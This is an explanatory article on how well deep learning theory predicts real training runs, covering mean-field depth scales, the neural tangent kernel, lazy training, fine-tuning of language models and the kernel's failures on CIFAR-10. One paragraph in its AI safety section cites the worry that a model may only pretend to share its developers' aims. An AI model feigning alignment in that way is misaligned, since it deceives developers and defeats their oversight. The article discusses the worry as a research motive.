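# Quantitative predictions from deep learning theory tested on real training runs

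## What counts as a quantitative prediction about training

Deep learning theory is the attempt to explain mathematically how neural networks learn. Much of the older work produced guarantees, which rarely came close to what happened in actual training runs. In the past decade or so, theorists have also derived numbers and curves that anyone can check by training a network and measuring it.

A neural network is a function with a large set of adjustable numbers, its weights or parameters. It turns an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, into an output by way of a series of layers. Each unit in a layer takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and applies a simple nonlinear function, the activation function, to the result. The layers between input and output are hidden layers. The number of units in a hidden layer is the width, written $n$, and the number of layers is the depth.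 A loss function measures how far the outputs fall from the right answers on a set of training examples. Training lowers the loss by gradient descent, which repeats one step many times:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \nabla L(\theta_t)$$

Here $\theta_t$ stands for all the weights after $t$ steps, and $\nabla L$ is the gradient, the direction in which the loss $L$ rises fastest. The learning rate $\eta$ sets the step size. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient from a small batch of examples at each step. Training error is the share of mistakes on the examples used for training, and test error is the share on new examples. A network generalizes well when its test error is not much larger than its training error.

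*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) points out that an experimenter knows the update rule exactly and can record every weight, activation and gradient. Training is still hard to predict because the rule couples millions or billions of weights and the data have no simple description.

### From guarantees to predictions

Classical learning theory mostly avoids the training process by using a single bound on the gap between training and test error that holds for every function the network could represent. Because this bound covers the worst case, it is useful only if the set of functions is small in some sense. One measure of size is Rademacher complexity, which is how well the best function in the set can match labels chosen by coin flips. If some function can match any such labels, the complexity is close to its maximum of 1 and the bound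 is vacuous, meaning that it permits any test error.

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) roughly tested this definition in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, first with the true labels and then with random ones. A network with about 1.65 million weights reached 100% training accuracy both times, but its test accuracy was 85.75% with true labels and 9.78%, or chance level, with random ones. The architecture, optimizer and hyperparameters (the settings people choose before training) were the same in both runs, so a complexity measure that depends only on these has the same value in both and cannot explain the difference in test accuracy. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) similarly concludes that deep networks have no simple model class, even in an effective sense,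 yet generalize on natural data.

Theorists responded with bounds that depend on the trained weights, for instance on their distance from their starting values. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, tested how these bounds change with the amount of data. They trained five-layer networks of width 1,024 on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, using one example per step. Test error fell with the number of training examples $m$ as $m^{-0.43}$, while the bounds grew at least as fast as $m^{0.68}$. Ten times as much data cut the error by a factor of 2.7 but raised the bounds by a factor of nearly 5. The problem was less severe with larger batches. Nagarajan and Kolter also proved that better constants cannot always fix the problem. In some settings, a bound of this type stays nearly vacuous even if it covers only the functions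 that gradient descent finds, all of which have tiny test error.

*A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* (Leroux and Marcus, 2026) describes non-vacuous generalization bounds that cover only the part of parameter space that training visits. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) derives bounds for language models that tighten as the models grow. Even a tight bound is consistent with any measured error below it. A prediction of average behaviour is easier to refute, because the measured value can turn out either too high or too low.

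### Why theorists take limits

Theorists usually predict average behaviour by taking some quantity to infinity. Physicists derive the ideal gas law for infinitely many particles, yet it describes the air in a real container well. For networks, theorists use the infinite-width limit, the simplified behaviour that a network approaches as its layers get wider. At initialization, the input to each unit is a sum of $n$ random terms. When $n$ is large, this sum is nearly Gaussian by the central limit theorem, so a few averages can replace a description of every weight.

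The limit depends on how one chooses to shrink the initial weights and learning rates as $n$ grows. In the lazy regime, the weights barely move and a fixed kernel governs training, whereas under maximal-update parameterization (muP) the hidden layers keep changing at any width. Experiments are needed to tell which of these resembles a real network.

A prediction of the size of the error at finite width also counts as a quantitative prediction. Many theorists believe that practical networks are noisy, finite approximations to infinite ones. Simon and colleagues call this belief the Discretization Hypothesis and concede that nobody has yet made it precise or proved it. They say it would be refuted if being finite gave networks a general benefit that they could not get in any other way.

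### Four kinds of prediction and four questions

The most direct prediction a theory can make is a definite value for a measured quantity. For example, gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ should settle where the curvature of the loss is close to $2/\eta$.

An exponent gives the rate at which one quantity changes with another. If loss falls as $D^{-\alpha}$ with the amount of data $D$, a theory might predict $\alpha$ but not the overall level of the loss. *thoughts on learning mechanics*, a sympathetic response to Simon and colleagues, explains that theorists want to predict this exponent so much because it depends on everything about the data, the architecture and the training algorithm. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that no framework can yet predict such exponents robustly in realistic settings.

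A theory can also predict where something happens, such as the model size at which test error peaks or the depth beyond which training fails. Or it can predict an invariance, something that stays the same as the network grows. For example, a theory might predict that a narrow network and a wide one have the same best learning rate, and this can be right even if nobody can calculate that rate.

Agreement between theory and experiment can mean a great deal or almost nothing, and four questions help to tell which:

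1. Did the theorists fix the number before the measurement?
2. How many constants did they fit to the data?
3. Did the run satisfy the theory's assumptions?
4. Would a rival account predict the same?

A prediction can use fitted constants and still be tested. A curve with one fitted constant passes a real test if it also holds for new datasets, but a curve with four constants fitted to six data points has hardly been tested. If a prediction holds in a run that violates the theory's assumptions, the theory may be more general than its derivation, or the agreement may have some other cause. Rival theories are probably the easiest thing to overlook, because a plot showing that one theory matches the data doesn't show whether others would match it equally well.

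### An example: how deep a network can be and still train

In *Deep Information Propagation* (2016), Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues asked how many layers a plain network can have before training fails. They used mean-field theory, a method from physics that replaces many interacting parts with their average effect. Each initial weight is drawn from a Gaussian with variance $\sigma_w^2/n$, and each bias (a constant added to a unit's input) starts with variance $\sigma_b^2$.

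Feed two different inputs into such a network and follow the correlation $c^l$ between their signals after layer $l$. In a wide network the correlation at one layer determines the correlation at the next. Two identical inputs stay identical, so $c = 1$ is always a fixed point. Whether it attracts nearby values depends on

$$\chi_1 = \sigma_w^2\, \mathbb{E}\left[\phi'(\sqrt{q^*}\,z)^2\right]$$

where $\phi'$ is the slope of the activation function, $q^*$ is the variance at which the signal settles and $z$ is a standard Gaussian variable. If $\chi_1 < 1$, all inputs end up looking alike (the ordered phase). If $\chi_1 > 1$, even nearly identical inputs drift apart (the chaotic phase). In both phases the correlation approaches its final value $c^*$ exponentially:

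$$|c^l - c^*| \sim e^{-l/\xi_c}$$

The depth scale $\xi_c$ measures how many layers the difference between two inputs lasts. In the ordered phase $\xi_c = -1/\ln \chi_1$, so $\chi_1 = 0.9$ gives about 9.5 layers and $\chi_1 = 0.99$ gives about 100. At $\chi_1 = 1$, the edge of chaos, the scale becomes infinite. The researchers hypothesized that a network can train only if its depth is not much larger than $\xi_c$, because otherwise the output contains almost no information about the input.

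They then trained networks of 10 to 300 layers on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with $\sigma_w^2$ between 1 and 4. As $\sigma_w^2$ varied, the maximum depth at which networks trained stayed close to $6\xi_c$.

The formula for $\xi_c$ came from the theory alone and contains nothing measured in training, so the shape of the border was a prediction. The factor of six is a fitted constant. Schoenholz and colleagues drew curves at one to six times $\xi_c$ over an MNIST plot and saw that networks appeared to train up to about the sixth, where the signal has shrunk by a factor of $e^6$, or about 400. They remarked that it would be interesting to understand why. The same multiple held up when they drew it over results for CIFAR-10, for longer training and for a different optimizer.

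The experiment met the theory's assumptions only in part. The theory describes infinitely wide, fully connected, untrained networks with bounded activation functions such as tanh. The networks in the experiment started out that way, apart from their finite width. But the theory doesn't describe training, so the claim that a network will train if signals get through it at the start is a hypothesis, which the experiment supports. A more direct test of the theory used untrained networks 240 layers deep and 300 units wide. Gradients grew or shrank from layer to layer as calculated, except near the edge of chaos, where the researchers attributed the deviations mainly to finite size. The theory did not cover convolutional networks or rectified linear units, the unbounded activation function already common at the time.

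An older, competing explanation is that deep networks fail to train because their gradients vanish or explode. It has its own depth scale, $|1/\ln \chi_1|$, which equals $\xi_c$ in the ordered phase, so experiments on ordinary networks in that phase cannot distinguish the two explanations. Schoenholz and colleagues separated them using dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training. Under dropout, even two copies of the same input drift apart, so $\xi_c$ stays finite everywhere, while the size of the gradients can still remain stable near the old critical point. If gradient size determined whether networks train, very deep networks should still train there, but they did not. Dropping just 1% of units limited the trainable depth to about 100 layers, and $\xi_c$ also predicted the trainable region at 2% and 6%.

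This is better evidence than the match on the original plots because the two accounts predicted different outcomes in advance. The multiple of six is less certain because *Mean field theory for deep dropout networks* (2019) reported a more precise rule for the maximum trainable depth with dropout. Overall, the case is a successful prediction of a location, up to one unexplained factor.

### Why AI safety researchers care

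Simon and colleagues argue that results of this sort are adding up to a science, which they call learning mechanics. Their evidence is solvable toy models, useful limits, simple empirical laws, a growing theory of hyperparameters, and behaviour that recurs across very different networks. They argue that this science is worth pursuing partly for safety, because some regulation of powerful AI will probably be necessary and it is hard to regulate a technology that nobody can describe clearly. They also hope to strengthen the basis of mechanistic interpretability, the effort to reverse-engineer the algorithms inside trained networks. That field relies on working assumptions, such as that a network represents concepts as directions in its activations, and a theory of training might show when these hold.

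Hoogland (2025), in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, compares today's guardrails and dangerous-capability tests to early safety measures for steam engines. After a boiler explosion killed ten people at Norwich in 1817, a parliamentary committee recommended wrought iron, safety valves and pressure tests. The thermodynamics that explained the engines came decades later. Hoogland expects that today's AI safety measures will not be enough in the long run. The technical worry is that two models can reach the same training loss in different ways, and that even models that behave identically on the training data can behave differently after deployment. In the worst case, one of them is only pretending to share its developers' aims. Hoogland therefore wants a theory that links training data to a model's internal structure, and that structure to its behaviour. By that standard, correctly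 predicting the loss or the best learning rate is far from enough for safety.

Sceptics reply that theory has been hard to connect to frontier language models and that muP is the only clear practical success. In a discussion under *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, a post on the failure of the classical bounds, one defender compared the field to physics before the Second World War, which could explain only fragments of the sun's behaviour but was on the right track. The post's author answered that physicists of the 1930s already knew what the sun was made of and where its energy came from. On this view, deep learning theory has at best rudimentary counterparts to that knowledge, and the goals of learning mechanics have become too modest to be interesting.

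The same author partly retracted this in *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, after reading Schoenholz and colleagues, among others. The author credits the mean-field line of work, which led to muP, with cumulative progress and falsifiable predictions that held up in practice, but still sees no established explanation of why large networks generalize or which features they learn. In the comments, the author adds that muP by itself has no bearing on safety.

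Simon and colleagues anticipate the objection about language models. They agree that a first-principles account of such models will take considerable time, and in the near term they hope for "local theories" of single pieces, such as hyperparameter scaling. They also address the suggestion that AI will work out the theory before people do. They answer in part that safety will require some human oversight of AI systems, and that the overseers will need a theory they can understand.

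## The neural tangent kernel and the runs it describes

The mean-field formula for trainable depth describes networks only at initialization. In *Neural Tangent Kernel*, Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) extended the infinite-width analysis to training. They proved that, with the right scaling, gradient descent on an infinitely wide network is equivalent to kernel regression, an older method with an exact solution. A kernel measures how similar two inputs are, and kernel regression predicts the output for a new input from its similarity to each training example. For a very wide network, researchers can calculate the kernel before training starts.

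### From gradient descent to kernel regression

Write $f(x;\theta)$ for the network's output on input $x$, and suppose it is a single number. The neural tangent kernel (NTK) is the inner product of the network's gradients at two inputs:

$$K(x,x') = \nabla_\theta f(x;\theta)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x';\theta)$$

Each gradient lists how strongly the output responds to a small change in each weight. If two inputs have similar gradients, a training step that raises the output on one also raises it on the other.

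Now train on examples $(x_i, y_i)$ with the squared loss $L = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i (f(x_i)-y_i)^2$, and make the steps so small that training becomes a continuous process, known as gradient flow. The weights then follow

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = -\eta \sum_i (f_t(x_i)-y_i)\,\nabla_\theta f_t(x_i)$$

and by the chain rule the output on any input $x$ follows

$$\frac{df_t(x)}{dt} = -\eta \sum_i K_t(x,x_i)\,(f_t(x_i)-y_i)$$

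This equation is exact at any width. It is hard to solve because $K_t$ depends on the current weights, which keep changing. The way around this is to replace the network with its first-order expansion around the initial weights $\theta_0$:

$$f_{\text{lin}}(x;\theta) = f(x;\theta_0) + \nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)\cdot(\theta-\theta_0)$$

This linearized model is still a complicated function of $x$, but it is a straight-line function of the weights. Its gradient never changes, so its kernel keeps the initial value $K_0$. If $K_0$ also stands for the matrix of kernel values between all pairs of training examples, and $f_t$ and $y$ for the lists of outputs and targets, the errors on the training set are

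$$f_t - y = e^{-\eta K_0 t}(f_0 - y)$$

When training has run long enough for the exponential to vanish, and $K_0$ is invertible, the output on a new input $x$ is

$$f_\infty(x) = f_0(x) + K_0(x,X)\,K_0^{-1}(y-f_0)$$

where $K_0(x,X)$ lists the kernel values between $x$ and the training inputs. The second term is kernel regression, applied to whatever the initial network got wrong.

### Why width freezes the kernel

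All of this depends on the kernel staying fixed. A network with one hidden layer shows why it does when the layer is wide. Let

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}\sum_{j=1}^{n} a_j\,\phi(w_j\cdot x)$$

with every $a_j$ and every entry of $w_j$ drawn from a standard Gaussian. The derivative of the output with respect to any one weight contains the factor $1/\sqrt{n}$, so at a fixed learning rate each weight moves by about $1/\sqrt{n}$. A unit's effect on the output is its movement times its derivative, or about $1/n$. But gradient descent moves all $n$ units in directions that reduce the error, so their effects add up to a change of order one. At a width of 10,000, ignoring constants, each weight needs to move by only about a hundredth of its initial size.

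The kernel of this network is an average over units:

$$K(x,x') = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left[\phi(w_j\cdot x)\,\phi(w_j\cdot x') + a_j^2\,\phi'(w_j\cdot x)\,\phi'(w_j\cdot x')\;x\cdot x'\right]$$

The kernel is an average over many terms, so by the law of large numbers it is nearly the same for every random draw of the weights. Training changes each term by about $1/\sqrt{n}$, so it changes the average by no more than that.

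This is the lazy regime, in which the hidden activations on any given input hardly change, so the network does no feature learning. Dividing the output by $n$ instead of $\sqrt{n}$, and raising the learning rate by a factor of $n$ to compensate, gives a different limit in which each weight moves by an amount of order one and the hidden units adapt to the data. Simon and colleagues compare the lazy regime to elastic deformation, in which a small force stretches a material without rearranging its atomic structure, and the feature-learning regime to plastic deformation, in which a large force rearranges that structure.

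Jacot and colleagues proved that the kernel stays constant during training in infinitely wide, fully connected networks of any fixed depth. Their proof assumes a smooth activation function and takes the layers to infinite width one after another. The limiting kernel depends on the depth, the activation function and the scale of the initial weights, but not on the training data. *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* (Lee, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) lets all layers grow together and bounds the gap between the network's outputs and those of its linearization. If the learning rate is below a threshold set by the kernel's eigenvalues, this gap shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{n}$ as the width $n$ grows, and the bound holds throughout training. The result also holds in the standard parameterization if the learning rate scales as $1/n$.

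Several things follow that an experimenter can check without fitting any constants:

- The formulas give the whole training curve, for test examples as well as training examples.
- They give the final predictor. Across random initializations, its outputs should follow a Gaussian distribution with a mean and variance that one can calculate.
- They give the order of learning. Split the initial error along the eigenvectors of $K_0$, and the part with eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ decays as $e^{-\eta\lambda_i t}$. Parts of the target with large eigenvalues therefore come first.
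- The kernel should drift less in wider networks, at the stated rate or faster.

### Tests on networks of finite width

Jacot and colleagues tested how the error along a single kernel component decays, using 512 MNIST digits. They chose a target that differed from the network's initial output along only that component, so the output should approach it in a straight line at a known exponential rate. They trained networks of width 100, 1,000 and 10,000, and the wider ones stayed closer to both the line and the predicted curve. The narrow networks converged faster than predicted, probably because their kernels grew during training, which has the same effect as raising the learning rate. In a separate run of 200 steps, the kernel grew visibly at width 500 and hardly at all at width 10,000. The final predictor was less sensitive to width. Even networks of width 50 ended up close to the calculated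 distribution, though this was on a toy problem with four training points.

Lee and colleagues ran a much broader set of tests:

| Network | Width | Training data | Loss and method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fully connected, 3 hidden layers | 8,192 | 128 examples | Squared loss, full-batch gradient descent |
| Fully connected, 5 hidden layers | 2,048 | 256 CIFAR-10 images, two classes | Squared loss, full-batch gradient descent |
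| Convolutional, 3 hidden layers | 512 channels | 128 CIFAR-10 images, two classes | Squared loss, gradient descent with momentum |
| Fully connected, 2 hidden layers | 2,048 | 50,000 MNIST digits | Cross-entropy, SGD with momentum |
| Wide residual network | 1,024 channels | 50,000 CIFAR-10 images | Squared loss, SGD with momentum |

(Convolutional networks apply the same small filters across an image, and channels play the role of width. Residual networks add each block's input to its output. Cross-entropy is the usual loss for classification, and momentum carries part of each step over into the next.)

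In the first two rows, they compared the trained networks with curves calculated from the formulas. The mean and variance of 100 trained networks followed the calculated curves. In the five-layer network, the loss, the outputs on single examples and even individual weights did too. In the other rows, they trained the linearized model alongside the real one, and the two behaved alike. That comparison tests whether training is linear in the weights, but nobody calculated the curve beforehand.

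They also measured drift in networks with three hidden layers, trained for about 131,000 steps on 128 MNIST digits. The relative change in the weights fell as $1/\sqrt{n}$ in the first and last layers and as $1/n$ in the middle layers. The kernel's own change was closer to $1/n$ than to the guaranteed $1/\sqrt{n}$. This agrees with *Finite Depth and Width Corrections to the Neural Tangent Kernel*, in which Hanin and Nica (2019) calculated that the first training step changes the kernel by about $1/n$ on average at fixed depth. A finite network's initial kernel differs from the infinite-width kernel by about $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is more than it drifts in training, so predictions from the network's own kernel were more accurate.

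For fully connected networks with rectified linear units, Hanin and Nica showed that the width $n$ needed for the kernel approximation to hold depends on the depth $d$. The kernel's random spread at initialization grows roughly as $e^{5d/n}$, and its average change in the first step as $(d^2/n)\,e^{5d/n}$ for a given input size. If depth grows in proportion to width, the kernel remains random at initialization and still changes during training, however large the network gets. Lee and colleagues found that the error of the linear approximation fell with width but rose with the number of training examples.

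The residual network is the most impressive result in the table, but Samarin, Roth and Belius (2020), in *On the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel*, noted that the real network in that test reached somewhat under 80% training accuracy, and that a gap in test accuracy seemed to open towards the end. They also tried LeNet, a small convolutional network, with a learning rate tuned for the ordinary network. At its normal width, its outputs on MNIST immediately diverged from those of its linearization. The two behaved more alike as Samarin and colleagues multiplied the width. Lee and colleagues had deliberately used small learning rates, as the theory requires. Their predictions were fixed in advance and the agreement is a real success, but they set up the runs to meet the theory's assumptions.

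### Switching regimes by output scale alone

Width is only one way to make training lazy. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, showed that almost any smooth model becomes lazy if one multiplies its output by a large enough constant $\alpha$, as long as the output starts at zero. With a large multiplier, the weights need to move only about $1/\alpha$ to fit the targets, and over such a short distance any smooth function is nearly straight. For squared loss, training is close to linear when

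$$\kappa = \|f_0-y\|\,\frac{\|D^2 f\|}{\|Df\|^2} \ll 1$$

where $Df$ and $D^2f$ are the first and second derivatives of the output with respect to the weights, both taken at initialization. Multiplying the output by $\alpha$ multiplies both derivatives by $\alpha$, so $\kappa$ falls as $1/\alpha$. In the network with one hidden layer, $\kappa$ falls as $1/\sqrt{n}$ when the output carries the factor $1/\sqrt{n}$, but the bound on it does not shrink to zero when the factor is $1/n$.

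Simon and colleagues reproduced one of the original demonstrations, in which they trained a network with 200 hidden units to imitate a "teacher" network with three units. With a multiplier of 0.1, the hidden weights grew and clustered around the teacher's three directions. With a multiplier of 30, they hardly moved, though the loss still fell. Both runs used the same width, so width cannot explain the difference.

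Chizat and colleagues then tested VGG-11, a standard image classifier, on CIFAR-10. They subtracted the initial output so that training started from zero, and raised $\alpha$ from 1 to $10^7$ in powers of ten. Test accuracy dropped and then levelled off, as expected if the network was approaching its linear limit. To check this more directly, they measured the share of hidden units that were active on the same inputs before and after training. In widened networks at $\alpha = 10^7$, the share was 100% on average. These lazy networks were far less accurate than the ordinary ones, and Chizat and colleagues concluded that laziness probably does not explain the success of deep learning. They argued that the networks that perform well are far from the infinite-width limit, but did not dispute the theorem about that limit.

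### Fine-tuning language models

Lazy training is more plausible in a pretrained network, because the network may need only a small adjustment to do a new task. Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, calculated the kernel at the pretrained weights instead of at random ones. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a roughly 125-million-parameter language model that fills in missing words, on 14 classification tasks with 16 or 64 examples per class. A prompt turned each task into a fill-in-the-blank question.

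Kernel regression consistently came within 10% of fine-tuned performance on 12 of the 14 tasks. With 16 examples per class, it reached 88.3% on movie-review sentiment, against 89.0% for fine-tuning with SGD. On sorting questions by type, it reached only 56.0%, against 80.3%. Because a kernel can match the accuracy of fine-tuning that is not lazy, Malladi and colleagues made two further checks. They required the linearized model to recover at least half of the improvement from fine-tuning, and the average relative distance between the kernels before and after fine-tuning to stay below 2. Eight tasks passed consistently. The thresholds are lenient, and Malladi and colleagues say they chose them by hand. On news classification, the kernel solved the task even though fine-tuning with Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, did not behave like a kernel method.

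Their explanation is that a good prompt makes the new task resemble pretraining, so the model starts out nearly right and its weights need to move little. They proved that fine-tuning becomes lazy as width grows if the initial error on the task also vanishes with width. One comparison directly supports the role of prompts. Without them, the gap between the kernel and fine-tuning reached 16 percentage points on tasks where it was only 3 with them. Their explanation of the failures is weaker because they proposed it after seeing the results. For instance, they blame the result on question types on a prompt that consisted of a single colon.

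The same analysis covers Adam and low-rank adaptation (LoRA), both common in fine-tuning. Early in training, Adam uses little more than the sign of each gradient, so Malladi and colleagues derived a kernel made from signs. They also proved that LoRA, which trains only small additions to the weight matrices, keeps the kernel nearly unchanged if the additions have high enough rank. This may explain why LoRA can match full fine-tuning with SGD, but only where full fine-tuning is lazy.

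Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, tried to enforce lazy training by penalizing distance from the pretrained weights. They proved a bound on the gap between the fine-tuned model and its linearization, then fine-tuned RoBERTa-base with LoRA. On a sentiment task, a penalty of strength 10 reduced the distance the weights moved from 2.52 to 0.34, while accuracy fell only from 91.6% to 91.2%. But the gap in outputs between the real and linearized models shrank much less, from 2.79 to 2.30, and penalties between 0.1 and 2 made it larger than it was with no penalty. Keeping the weights close to their starting point evidently does not guarantee linear behaviour, and "explains" in the title seems too strong.

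Rahimi Afzal and colleagues also proposed to predict performance before training from the kernel's condition number, roughly the ratio of its largest to its smallest eigenvalue. When they trained the same weights on four datasets, accuracy fell as the condition number rose. Within one dataset, the number was of little use. On film reviews it ranged from about 10 to 5,900 depending on which weights they trained, while accuracy stayed between 89.49% and 89.56%.

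*Where You Backpropagate Matters* (2026) includes an empirical check of lazy behaviour when fine-tuning a larger model, LLaMA-3-8B, which is about 64 times the size of RoBERTa-base. Simon and colleagues cite recent evidence that language-model fine-tuning in general is nearly linear, but eight tasks out of 14, on one small model and with few examples, is weak evidence for such a general claim. Pretraining may well be different. *Linearized Attention Cannot Enter the Kernel Regime at Any Practical Width* (2026) reaches the conclusion in its title for a simplified form of attention, the operation at the core of modern language models.

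### Tracing predictions to training data

Linearization is also used in data attribution, which traces a prediction back to the training examples that influenced it. The direct method is to remove an example and train again, but repeating this for every example takes far too much computation. TRAK, a method from 2023, instead uses a linearized model to estimate the effect of removing an example. According to *Finding the Muses* (2025), TRAK computes each example's gradient, compresses the gradients with random projections, and combines results from several models trained on different subsets of the data. *Scalable Data Attribution via Forward-Only Test-Time Inference* (2025) applies the same linear approximation implicitly.

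TRAK linearizes the network around its final weights rather than its initial ones, as *MAGIC* (2025) points out. The kernel may therefore have changed a great deal during training, as long as the network is roughly linear near the final weights. TRAK is thus compatible with feature learning, and its usefulness is not evidence of lazy training. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) finds that the method's approximations introduce large errors into its influence estimates but still separate the examples with a large influence from those with a small one.

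## Where the neural tangent kernel's predictions failed

Jacot and colleagues proved their theorem for infinitely wide networks in the lazy regime. If the theorem also described the networks people normally train, a network and its kernel would reach about the same test accuracy, the kernel would hardly change during training, and both would improve at the same rate with more data. Researchers have tested these predictions, mostly on image classification, and found large discrepancies in ordinary settings.

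### Accuracy on CIFAR-10

In *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net*, Arora, Du and colleagues (2019) published the first efficient algorithm for computing the exact kernel of a convolutional network. They trained networks with 1,024 channels on CIFAR-10 and compared each with the infinite-width kernel of the same architecture. They left out data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images) and other techniques that the theory does not cover. Some of the networks used global average pooling, which averages each channel over the whole image just before the output.

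| Layers | Network, no pooling | Kernel, no pooling | Network, pooling | Kernel, pooling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 59.97% | 64.47% | 63.81% | 70.47% |
| 4 | 60.20% | 65.52% | 80.93% | 75.93% |
| 6 | 64.11% | 66.03% | 83.75% | 76.73% |
| 11 | 69.48% | 65.90% | 82.92% | 77.43% |
| 21 | 75.57% | 64.09% | 83.30% | 77.08% |

The best kernel was 10 points more accurate than any earlier fixed kernel on this dataset, but still about 6 points behind the best network. Without pooling, added depth made the networks almost 16 points more accurate but didn't improve the kernels. The kernels were more accurate at three layers, but this is weak evidence in their favor because the unpooled network of that depth never fully fitted its training data. These kernels are the exact infinite-width limit, so the gap can't come from a poor approximation, and finite width must help in some way.

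Samarin and colleagues compared networks with their own linearizations and found larger gaps. LeNet reached 62.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and its linearization reached 42.3%. When LeNet was 60 times its normal width, the accuracies were 78.8% and 65.6%. AlexNet, a much larger convolutional network, reached 53.8% on photographs of ten kinds of snake, against 35.2% for its linearization. However, the linearized LeNet classified only 42.9% of its CIFAR-10 training images correctly, which means that much of its gap came from failing to fit the training data.

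Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues (2020) ran a much larger comparison in *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks* and got more mixed results. The table gives test accuracy on CIFAR-10 for networks that use the scaling from the NTK proofs. Plain training means a small learning rate and no regularization. Weight decay penalizes large weights, and early stopping ends training when accuracy on held-out images is highest.

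| Network | Plain training | With weight decay and early stopping | NTK |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fully connected | 46.2% | 54.3% | 58.3% |
| Convolutional, no pooling | 60.7% | 75.9% | 66.8% |
| Convolutional, pooling | 80.6% | 81.2% | 77.0% |

The kernel outperformed the fully connected network even after tuning. The averaged output of 64 such networks performed as well as the kernel, which suggests that individual networks did worse mostly because of random variation between initializations.

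In the infinite-width limit, sharing filters across an image has no effect on the output unless the network also pools, so a kernel without pooling cannot benefit from the sharing. A finite network without pooling can benefit, but it outperformed the kernel only when the researchers combined weight decay with early stopping. Weight decay is one of the things that cause a network's behavior to differ from its kernel's.

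Accuracy gaps of a few points also depend on details such as preprocessing. Carefully tuned whitening, which reduces correlations between pixels, raised the pooled kernel's accuracy to 83.2%, within one or two points of the network's. Comparing accuracy at one dataset size can't show whether the kernel and the network learn in the same way.

### The kernel moves, and it improves

In *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) tracked the kernel while training a 20-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. They measured how far the matrix of kernel values had turned from its earlier direction, ignoring changes in overall size. The matrix turned quickly for the first two or three epochs (passes through the training data), then at a slow, steady rate. The same happened with a constant learning rate, so the usual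 practice of lowering the rate late in training does not explain the slowdown.

They then tested whether the movement was useful. They trained the network normally up to some epoch, linearized it, and trained the linearized model from then on. Linearizing at the start gives the ordinary NTK. Linearizing after three or four epochs instead cut the test error by at least a factor of three. Linearizing after 30 to 90 of the 200 epochs gave a model that performed about as well as the fully trained network.

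The NTK limit also requires tiny learning rates, so Fort and colleagues compared linearized training with ordinary training at the lowest rate that still converged in 1,000 epochs. Ordinary training did better than switching to linearized training in the first few epochs, but it had no advantage over a later switch. So a kernel that has already learned from the data can describe later training at a low learning rate, but the theory still fails at the start of training.

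Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, trained a convolutional network and computed its kernel at the end of training, sometimes called the after-kernel. Kernel regression with this kernel closely matched the network's accuracy, both when fitted to the same training images and when fitted to an equal number of fresh ones. However, the after-kernel is of little use for prediction because computing it requires training the network first.

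Vyas and colleagues disagree with Fort and colleagues about when the kernel settles. They plotted the kernel's test error against training time on logarithmic axes. The kernel stayed nearly constant for about 140 batches, or half an epoch, and then its error fell along a straight line until training error dropped below 5%. They saw no slower second phase, and they consider Fort and colleagues' data compatible with theirs when plotted the same way. Part of the disagreement is about what to measure, since a kernel matrix can change slowly while the error it produces keeps falling. On either account, the assumption of a fixed kernel fails very early in training.

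### Why a fixed kernel needs more examples

A simple target shows what a network gains by changing its kernel. Let each input $x$ have $d = 1{,}000$ independent Gaussian coordinates, and let the label depend on only one hidden direction $u$:

$$y = g(u\cdot x)$$

Here $u$ is a vector of length one that the learner does not know, and $g$ is some smooth curve.

At initialization, the weights of a fully connected network have no preferred direction, so its infinite-width kernel depends only on the lengths of two inputs and the angle between them. Because the kernel treats every direction alike, kernel regression has to find the quadratic part of $g$ among all quadratic functions of 1,000 variables, each of which has about 500,000 coefficients. For the cubic part, each candidate function has about 167 million.

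In *When Do Neural Networks Outperform Kernel Methods?* (2020), Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues proved a precise version of this. When inputs are spread evenly in all directions and the number of examples $m$ lies well between $d^k$ and $d^{k+1}$, kernel regression learns the part of the target up to degree $k$ and essentially nothing beyond it. With 10,000 examples in 1,000 dimensions, it learns only the linear part of $g$.

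A network can find $u$ first. Consider the first gradient step on one hidden unit when the network's output is still near zero. If the slope of the activation function is roughly constant, the step is proportional to the average of $y_i x_i$ over the training examples, and for Gaussian inputs

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} y_i x_i \;\approx\; \mathbb{E}[g'(u\cdot x)]\,u \;+\; \text{noise of length about } \sqrt{d/m}$$

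when the labels have variance of about one. The first term points along $u$. With 10,000 examples the noise has a length of about 0.3, so a first term of length one would stand out clearly. As the hidden weights turn towards $u$, the problem shrinks from 1,000 dimensions to fitting a curve in one.

In the lazy regime the gradient points the same way, but the weights move too little to change what the hidden units respond to. The shortcut also requires the average slope of $g$ to be nonzero. If $g$ is symmetric, like a parabola, the first term vanishes and the network needs more data to find the direction.

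Ghorbani and colleagues cite proofs that training one hidden unit to learn a single-neuron target takes about $d \log d$ examples, or roughly 7,000 here, ignoring constants. The kernel's error on such a target stays above some fixed level even if the number of examples grows as any fixed power of $d$.

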